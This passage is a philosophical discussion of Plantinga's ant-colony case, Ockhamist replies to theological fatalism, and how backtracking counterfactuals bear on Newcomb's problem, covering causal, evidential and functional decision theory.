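Widerker's story about the puppy in Jones's long grass has the same structure as the ant case, but he uses it to argue against Ockhamism. Each link in the story, from God's foreknowledge through the warning and the voice to Smith's belief, is causally necessary for the next. Plausibly, someone who controls a necessary condition of an event also controls the event. So if Jones can refrain from mowing, his power over what God believed extends to what Smith heard and believed, and Widerker denies that Jones has that power. The argument is meant to work even if God's own beliefs are soft facts.

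Pendergraft and Coates reply with a dilemma. Widerker needs a backtracking counterfactual to be true of some hard fact about the past, namely that it would not have been a fact if Jones had refrained from mowing. Pendergraft and Coates ask whether each link in the chain entails that Jones mows.

- *If it does*, as God's warning arguably does, then by Plantinga's reasoning it is a soft fact, and the Ockhamist can allow that Jones has power over it.
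- *If it does not*, as with Smith's belief, then it is a hard fact. But then it could have been a fact even if Jones had refrained, since Smith might simply have been mistaken, and there is little reason to accept the backtracking counterfactual.

They treat an example of Peter van Inwagen's in the same way. In 1900 God creates a monument out of nothing, inscribed with the prediction that van Inwagen will lie at 11:46 on a certain morning in December 2006. If the monument's existence entails the lie, an Ockhamist can call it a soft fact. If it doesn't, the inscription threatens van Inwagen's freedom no more than the same prediction written in the sky by a pilot hired by a friend.

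Widerker argues that God's warnings and promises are hard facts, even though they entail something about the future, because people can hear and remember them and they leave traces. Pendergraft and Coates answer that the traces come only from the part of the fact that concerns the past.

They do not discuss the ants, and their dilemma does not fit the ant case well. The ants' arrival does not entail that Paul leaves his lawn alone, so an Ockhamist cannot call it a soft fact on that ground. But there is good reason to accept the backtracking counterfactual, because it follows from what Plantinga stipulates about God's foreknowledge and plans. The ants *could* have arrived and Paul mowed over them, but if he had mowed, they *would* not have arrived.

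Pendergraft and Coates might object that this appeals to God's beliefs again, which Widerker's argument was meant to leave aside. But an Ockhamist already accepts that God would have believed something else if Paul had been going to mow. Anyone who accepts that and grants that God would have acted on the belief must either deny that Paul can mow or accept, as Plantinga does, that he has counterfactual power over a hard fact.

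Fischer (1991), in *Snapshot Ockhamism*, warns against a similar move he calls "Bootstrapping Ockhamism". Its defenders claim that people can have power over certain hard facts through their power over the soft facts connected with them. Fischer points out that leaving his office would falsify some soft fact about the past, but that this does not show he can leave, since he might be chained to his chair. Plantinga avoids this mistake because he assumes Paul's ability rather than inferring it from the softness of God's belief.

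Fischer's other, more serious worry is about causal determination. Suppose that the state of the universe in 1900, together with the laws of nature, determined that Jones would go to a football game in 1990. If people can have power over hard facts, perhaps Jones could have stayed at home, and if he had, the state of the universe in 1900 would have been different. Plantinga thinks that causal determination rules out freedom, so he needs some reason for treating the ants differently from the universe in 1900.

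### What depends on what

Counterfactual dependence runs in both directions, so it does not supply the reason. If Paul had mowed, God would have believed that he would, and if God had believed that he would, Paul would have mowed. Todd and Fischer add that God's decrees also depend counterfactually on human acts, although a decree explains the act and not the other way round. Some philosophers therefore appeal to *explanatory* dependence and say that God believed that Paul would not mow because Paul would not mow.

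Swenson builds this into a new principle of the fixity of the past. A person can do something at a time only if, in some possible world, the person does it and all the earlier facts that do not depend explanatorily on the person's choice at that time are the same. God's intention to protect the ants does not depend on Paul's choice, so it stays fixed, but God's belief and the ants' arrival do depend on it, so they can differ. In some possible world God has the same intention, the ants never come, and Paul mows, so the principle gives no reason to deny that Paul can mow. Determinism remains a threat, because the state of the universe in 1900 does not depend on whether Jones goes to a football game, and the principle therefore holds it fixed.

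Cyr and Law show that the ant case also differs from Fischer's example of an old sailor. The sailor telephones the weather service at nine every morning and never sails at noon if the forecast is bad. Today the forecast was bad. Given his habits, if he had sailed at noon, the forecast would have been good. But the forecast does not depend on whether he sails, so the dependence view holds it fixed, unlike the ants' arrival. Philosophers have often treated the two kinds of case alike.

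Fischer and Tognazzini object that the hard past is fixed because it is over and done with, and that a past event is just as over even if it depended on something later. Swenson answers with an example about a time machine. Suppose you believe you are sitting in one, and that the past and the laws of nature entail that you will travel to 1492 if and only if you press the button in front of you. Whether you appeared in 1492 is already a fact about the past, yet it would still seem to you that you could press the button or leave it alone. Swenson concludes that the past seems fixed to us only because we assume it does not depend on what we do now. The example does not require time travel to be possible, since it concerns only how things would seem to someone who believed in it. Swenson's account seems to explain why the principle that the past is fixed is attractive, though a fatalist can still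 deny that any past event depends on a later choice.

The dependence view also gives people a good deal of power. Todd and Fischer imagine that God whispers to a man named Diego that Jones will sit down at a certain time. Because Diego believes this, he sets off an explosion that kills five people. If explanations can be chained, the five died yesterday because Jones is going to sit, and Jones now seems to have a choice about whether they died. Todd and Fischer find this jarring. They point out that Plantinga is committed to less, since he claims only that Paul could act in such a way that the ants would not have come, not that Paul has a choice about whether they came. But Swenson needs a chain of this kind if the ants' arrival is to depend on Paul.

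A case that Todd has developed at length makes the difficulty sharper. Jones will do something seriously wrong by sitting at a certain time, and God has already punished him for it with ten hours in the local jail. God punished him because he will sit, just as God believed that he would sit because he will. Todd and Fischer think that a person whom God has already justly punished for an act could not avoid doing it. If Jones could avoid it, he would have to be able to act in such a way that one of the following was true:

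- The punishment was unjust. But God, they assume, cannot punish unjustly.
- He spent the ten hours in jail, but they were not a punishment. This seems to require that nobody can be punished for a crime he did not commit, which is false.
- He was never in jail.

Anyone who accepts the ant colony case can choose the last of these, since Jones's time in jail is related to his sitting in the same way that the ants' arrival is related to Paul's not mowing the lawn. This is harder to believe about Jones, who may remember being in the cell. But a vivid memory of a past event does not make the event any more past, so if the claim about Jones is wrong, the fault should lie in something that the two cases share.

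The dependence view does limit how God could use foreknowledge, if nothing can help to explain itself. In Swenson's example, God could not put Jones in a certain situation *because* he foresaw that it would cause Jones freely to sit. Jones's sitting would explain God's belief, the belief would explain the situation, and the situation would explain the sitting. The ant case would be circular in the same way if Paul spared the lawn because he had noticed the ants and liked them. His decision would explain why God let the ants in, and their being there would explain his decision. Plantinga avoids this by giving Paul no such motive and by making the ants look unremarkable. But the ants must also not influence Paul's decision in ways he doesn't recognize. If they bit him on Monday and put him off gardening for the week, the explanation would be circular even if he blamed mosquitoes.

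## What does the case imply for Newcomb's problem?

Plantinga's second example, after the ants, is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice in which the person with power over the past has a good reason to care about it. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

In Plantinga's version, you face two opaque boxes. Box B contains $1,000, and box A contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box A. An extremely knowledgeable being put the money there eighty years ago. She put $1,000,000 in box A if she believed you would take only that box, and left it empty if she believed you would take both. You know all this, and you know that many people have faced the same choice before you. In the vast majority of cases, those who took both boxes found box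 A empty, and those who took only box A found the million.

### Two inconclusive arguments

One-boxers, who would take only box A, argue that the being would have known your choice, whichever you made. You would therefore get $1,000,000 if you took only box A and $1,000 if you took both.

Two-boxers reason from the fact that the money has been in the boxes for eighty years. If the boxes hold $1,001,000, you get all of it by taking both and $1,000 less by taking only box A. If they hold $1,000, you get all of it by taking both and nothing by taking only box A. Either way, taking both gets you $1,000 more.

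Plantinga thinks neither argument is conclusive, and he finds two possible mistakes in the two-boxer's. The two-boxer may be arguing that since $1,001,000 is there, it would still be there if you took both boxes. But "A is true, so A would be true if P were true" is not a valid form of argument. If a lamp is off, it doesn't follow that it would still be off if you pressed the switch. The two-boxer will reply that money in a sealed box is different, because nothing you do now affects what went into the box eighty years ago, but that is a further premise, and it is the one in dispute.

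The two-boxer may instead start from the plain truth that if $1,001,000 were there and you took both boxes, you would get $1,001,000. He then concludes that if $1,001,000 were there, it would be true that if you took both boxes, you would get $1,001,000. This step, called exportation, is invalid for counterfactuals, as the ant case shows. The ants are in the yard, and Paul would destroy the colony if they were there and he mowed, but it is false that he would destroy it if he mowed.

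Plantinga thinks that the one-boxer "has a better time of it", but that this position also relies on a premise that is not part of the puzzle, that if you took both boxes, the being *would* have known. Her record makes this probable at best, and Plantinga wonders whether it does even that. His doubt is reasonable, because the record shows what people chose and what they found, but not what they would have found if they had chosen differently.

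### God as the predictor

Plantinga closes the gap in the one-boxer's argument by making the predictor an omniscient God and adding any one of four conditions, which he lists from strongest to weakest:

1. God is essentially omniscient.
2. God is omniscient in every possible world in which you exist.
3. God is omniscient both in the worlds in which you take only box A and in those in which you take both.
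4. God would have been omniscient whichever choice you made.

He also assumes that the other conditions of the puzzle do not depend on your choice, so that God would have followed the same plan for filling the boxes whatever you did. The argument then runs as follows, with Plantinga's numbering:

- (35) If you were to take both boxes, God would have believed that you would take both.
- (36) If you were to take both boxes and God had believed that you would, God would have put nothing in box A.
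- (37) So if you were to take both boxes, God would have put nothing in box A.

The inference uses Limited Transitivity, the rule that also yields the conclusion about the ants. It follows from (37) that if you took both boxes, you would get only $1,000. A parallel argument shows that if you took only box A, you would get $1,000,000. Plantinga concludes that you should take only box A, and that only people whose intellects are "clouded by unseemly greed" will resist. He does not need to assume that God *could not* have been wrong, because the fourth condition is enough.

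Now suppose that you will in fact take both boxes. Then the following is true:

- (38) There was only $1,000 there eighty years ago.

You have the power to take only box A, and if you did, (38) would have been false. But (38) is strictly about the past. It is therefore a second hard fact, alongside the ants' arrival, over which someone has counterfactual power. The two cases match step by step:

| | The ants | The boxes |
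|---|---|---|
| What the person will do | Paul will not mow | You will take both boxes |
| What the person could do instead | Mow | Take only box A |
| What God would then have foreseen | The mowing | Your taking only box A |
| What God would then have done | Kept the ants out | Put $1,000,000 in box A |
| The hard fact that would not have been a fact | The ants moved in last Saturday | Only $1,000 was there eighty years ago |

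Taking only box A does not *entail* that God put a million in it, because he might have had a different plan. So (38), like the ants' arrival, is still accidentally necessary on Plantinga's final definition (44).

Paul may know nothing about God's interest in the ants, but you know how God decided what to put in the boxes and can use this in choosing. This need not make the explanation circular, because you are acting on your knowledge of God's plan, not of what is in box A. It would be circular if box A were transparent and you took only that box because you saw the million in it.

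### The reply from causal decision theory

Many philosophers who have studied Newcomb's problem would take both boxes. They rely on causal decision theory, the view that people should judge a choice by what it would cause.

Suppose the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. One way to compare the options is to ask how much you should expect to have, given that you choose each of them:

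- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

A predictor need not be nearly this good for one-boxing to come out ahead. Anything above 50.05% will do.

The causal decision theorist instead starts with the probability *p* that the million is already in box A and keeps it the same for both options. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

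Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early version of this theory in 1978. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, summarizes their example of King Solomon, who is tempted to commit adultery. Solomon has learned that kings without charisma tend to face revolts, that charisma is purely genetic, and that adultery is a sign of lacking it. Abstaining would be good news about his genes, but it would be irrational to abstain for that reason, since it would not make him more charismatic. Gibbard and Harper think taking only box A is the same mistake, which Lewis calls "an irrational policy of managing the news".

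Plantinga's one-boxer can agree that if Solomon abstained, his genes would be just as they are. Plantinga argues for one-boxing from claims about what *would* happen, not from the 99% calculation. Gibbard and Harper also use such claims, weighting each outcome by the probability that it would come about if you performed the act. If (37) and its counterpart for box A are certain, this rule favors taking only box A. Kevin Dorst argues more generally that people attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to its non-causal rival than it first appears, or stop explaining causal decision theory in terms of counterfactuals.

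Two-boxers therefore need to say which counterfactuals should guide a choice. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says he is persuaded only by normal counterfactuals, not by backtracking ones, according to which the past would have been different if you had acted differently. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines you and someone else discussing a tall building with no safety net below. The other person says that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks sound true, but anyone deciding whether to jump should rely on the first.

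One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their boxes held no million when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. He admits that one-boxers can consistently reject this reply, and calls the dispute a standoff.

When the predictor is an essentially omniscient God, the two-boxer cannot keep all of the past the same, because there is no possible world in which God believed that you would take both boxes and you take only one. Craig concludes that Lewis's way of evaluating counterfactuals then favors one-boxing by itself, since in every possible world in which you take both boxes, God left box A empty. This does not follow, because God's omniscience guarantees what he believed but not what he did with the money. Suppose you will take only box A,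 and the million is there. There is a possible world in which you take both, God foresaw it, and he put the million in box A anyway. That world preserves more of the past than one in which the box was always empty. A two-boxer could therefore accept (35) and reject (36), just as someone might say that if Paul mowed, God would have foreseen it and let the ants in regardless. Plantinga rules this out by stipulating that God's plan for the boxes does not depend on your choice, and Craig needs the same stipulation.

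A bolder two-boxer could accept (35) to (37) and still take both boxes. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, attributes to Fischer the view that one can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still appeal to the extra $1,000, but Carlson thinks the argument fails. The two positions are certainly hard to combine. Suppose box A is empty. The two-boxer says that you would get nothing by taking it alone, but the counterfactuals he has accepted imply that you would get $1,000,000. He would have to say that the right choice doesn't depend on what would happen if you acted differently.

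In a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel, Fischer (2001) favors taking two boxes if the predictor is never wrong but could be, and one box if the predictor cannot be wrong. Sobel agrees about the first predictor, but thinks Fischer's own principles make whatever you choose rational by default with the second. That would make sense if foreknowledge left you only one option. But Plantinga thinks you can take either one box or two, so he needs a reason to prefer one choice over the other.

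### The defence of backtracking

Craig discusses *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (Horgan 1981), which defends backtracking. Counterfactuals are vague because they depend on which possible situations we count as most like the actual one. Lewis normally gives priority to keeping the past the same, but in Newcomb's problem Horgan gives priority to keeping the predictor right, even if this means a slightly different past. He argues that you are virtually certain that the predictor has foreseen your actual choice, whatever it is, so situations in which the predictor is wrong are irrelevant to your decision.

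This will not persuade a convinced two-boxer. Lewis also expects the predictor to be right and box A to be empty. He denies only that box A would have been full if he had left box B behind. Ellery Eells accused Horgan of assuming backtracking in order to defend it. Horgan replied that he relied only on a certainty that does not depend on any belief about what you will choose, but he eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate".

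Craig thinks Horgan gave up too soon. Two-boxers defend their reading of counterfactuals by citing further counterfactuals, and Craig thinks it reasonable to require a defence that doesn't. He also endorses John Ferejohn's alternative way of setting out the options, in which the two possible states of the world are that the predictor is right and that it is wrong. Two-boxing is then no longer better in both states, because if the predictor is right, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

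Holding fixed that the predictor is right will not break the stalemate between one-boxers and two-boxers either. If the million is in box A, you make the prediction right by taking only that box and wrong by taking both. A causal decision theorist will therefore not treat the prediction's accuracy as settled independently of your choice.

Craig's case for one-boxing is stronger when the predictor is God. J. L. Mackie had objected that one-boxing makes sense only if your choice causes the earlier prediction. Craig answers that your choice makes it true that you will take only box A, and that God knows this because he knows all truths. Making a proposition true is not causing it to be true, so your choice causes nothing in the past. Craig thinks even people who take both boxes in the original puzzle should take only box A here. Nozick allowed that one-boxing would be the obvious choice if the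 predictor somehow saw the future.

The two-boxer can use Craig's answer against him. If your choice doesn't cause God's belief, it doesn't cause the million to be there, and for Lewis this is a decisive reason to take both boxes. Plantinga would also deny that you can now cause the million to be there, so he and Craig have to hold that you may rationally act on a dependence that is not causal. This seems right in God's case, though it was wrong in Solomon's. Your choice explains what God believed, and God filled the boxes because of that belief, whereas Solomon's adultery does not explain his genes.

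Nozick also imagined an onlooker who can see into box A from behind and hopes you will take both boxes. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, says causal decision theorists use this sort of perspective to dispel an illusion of control, in which people confuse control over what they should believe with control over how things are. Craig replies that if the predictor is God, a well-informed onlooker would have nothing to hope for. On seeing the million, the onlooker would know you were going to take only box A, and would be glad. Craig adds that if you saw the million yourself and took both boxes anyway, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or somehow unreal. It seems simpler to say that in that case you would never have seen it.

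### Predictors who could be wrong

Plantinga's Michael knows whether you will take one box or two, and he would have known it whichever you did, but he is not essentially omniscient, so he could be wrong. If he fills the boxes according to the same plan, the argument from (35) to (37) works with him in God's place, and you should take only box A.

The case of Michael also leads Plantinga to doubt that you can do whatever you do in some possible world with the same hard past. Suppose Michael believes that you will take both boxes. His belief and all the other hard facts about the past do not entail that you will. So in some possible world with the same hard past, you take only box A and Michael is wrong. Yet you do not have the power to make Michael wrong, because if you took only box A, he would have believed that you would.

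The two-boxer also has a reply to the case of Michael that was not available in the case of God. Because Michael could have been wrong, we can consistently suppose that his belief stays the same while you choose differently. Lewis would suppose this and say that if you took the other option, Michael would have been wrong. *Two-boxing is irrational* explains that on Gibbard and Harper's reading, this holds even for an "infallible" predictor, if "infallible" means only that the predictor is always in fact right. Plantinga can stipulate that Michael would have known about the different choice, but the two-boxer will deny that we should act on that kind of counterfactual.

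An ordinary predictor's good record does not settle what a player should choose, even setting counterfactuals aside. Isaac Levi pointed out that most of her predictions can be right even if most people who make one of the choices do not find what she promised. Suppose she predicts that 10 of 1,000 players will take only box A, and all 10 do. She predicts that the other 990 will take both, and 900 do. She is right 91% of the time, but only 10 of the 100 one-boxers found the million. Plantinga avoids this difficulty by describing her record in terms of what the people who made each choice found.

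Kuźniar (2024), in *Kompatybilizm teologiczny a problem Newcomba*, recommends taking two boxes if the predictor is a superb scientist and one if the predictor is an essentially omniscient God. The scientist works from the laws of nature and earlier facts, such as the state of your nervous system. According to Kuźniar, those facts would have been the same if you had chosen differently, so the scientist would have made the same prediction and been wrong. The prediction is like the weather forecast in the case of the old sailor, which does not depend on whether he sails. A clairvoyant or a foreknowing God, however, would have believed something else because you would have chosen something else. On this view, the ant case supports one-boxing only when the prediction depends on the choice, as God's does. In the scientist's version, the causal decision theorist is still right to take both boxes.

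Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, however, hold that you should take only box A even if the predictor is a scientist with no foreknowledge, provided that she has accurately modelled how you make decisions. Their functional decision theory treats your decision as the output of a procedure and asks what would happen if that procedure had a different output. If the scientist predicted your choice by running the same procedure, her prediction would have been different too, just as two calculators that add correctly must give the same sum. Like Plantinga, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the past prediction would have been different if you had chosen differently, although your choice does not cause it. But in their theory the choice and the prediction match because both come from the same procedure, while in Plantinga's example God simply knows what you will freely do. A choice that is free in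 the libertarian sense may not be the output of any fixed procedure, and God could foresee Paul's mowing without modelling how Paul decides.
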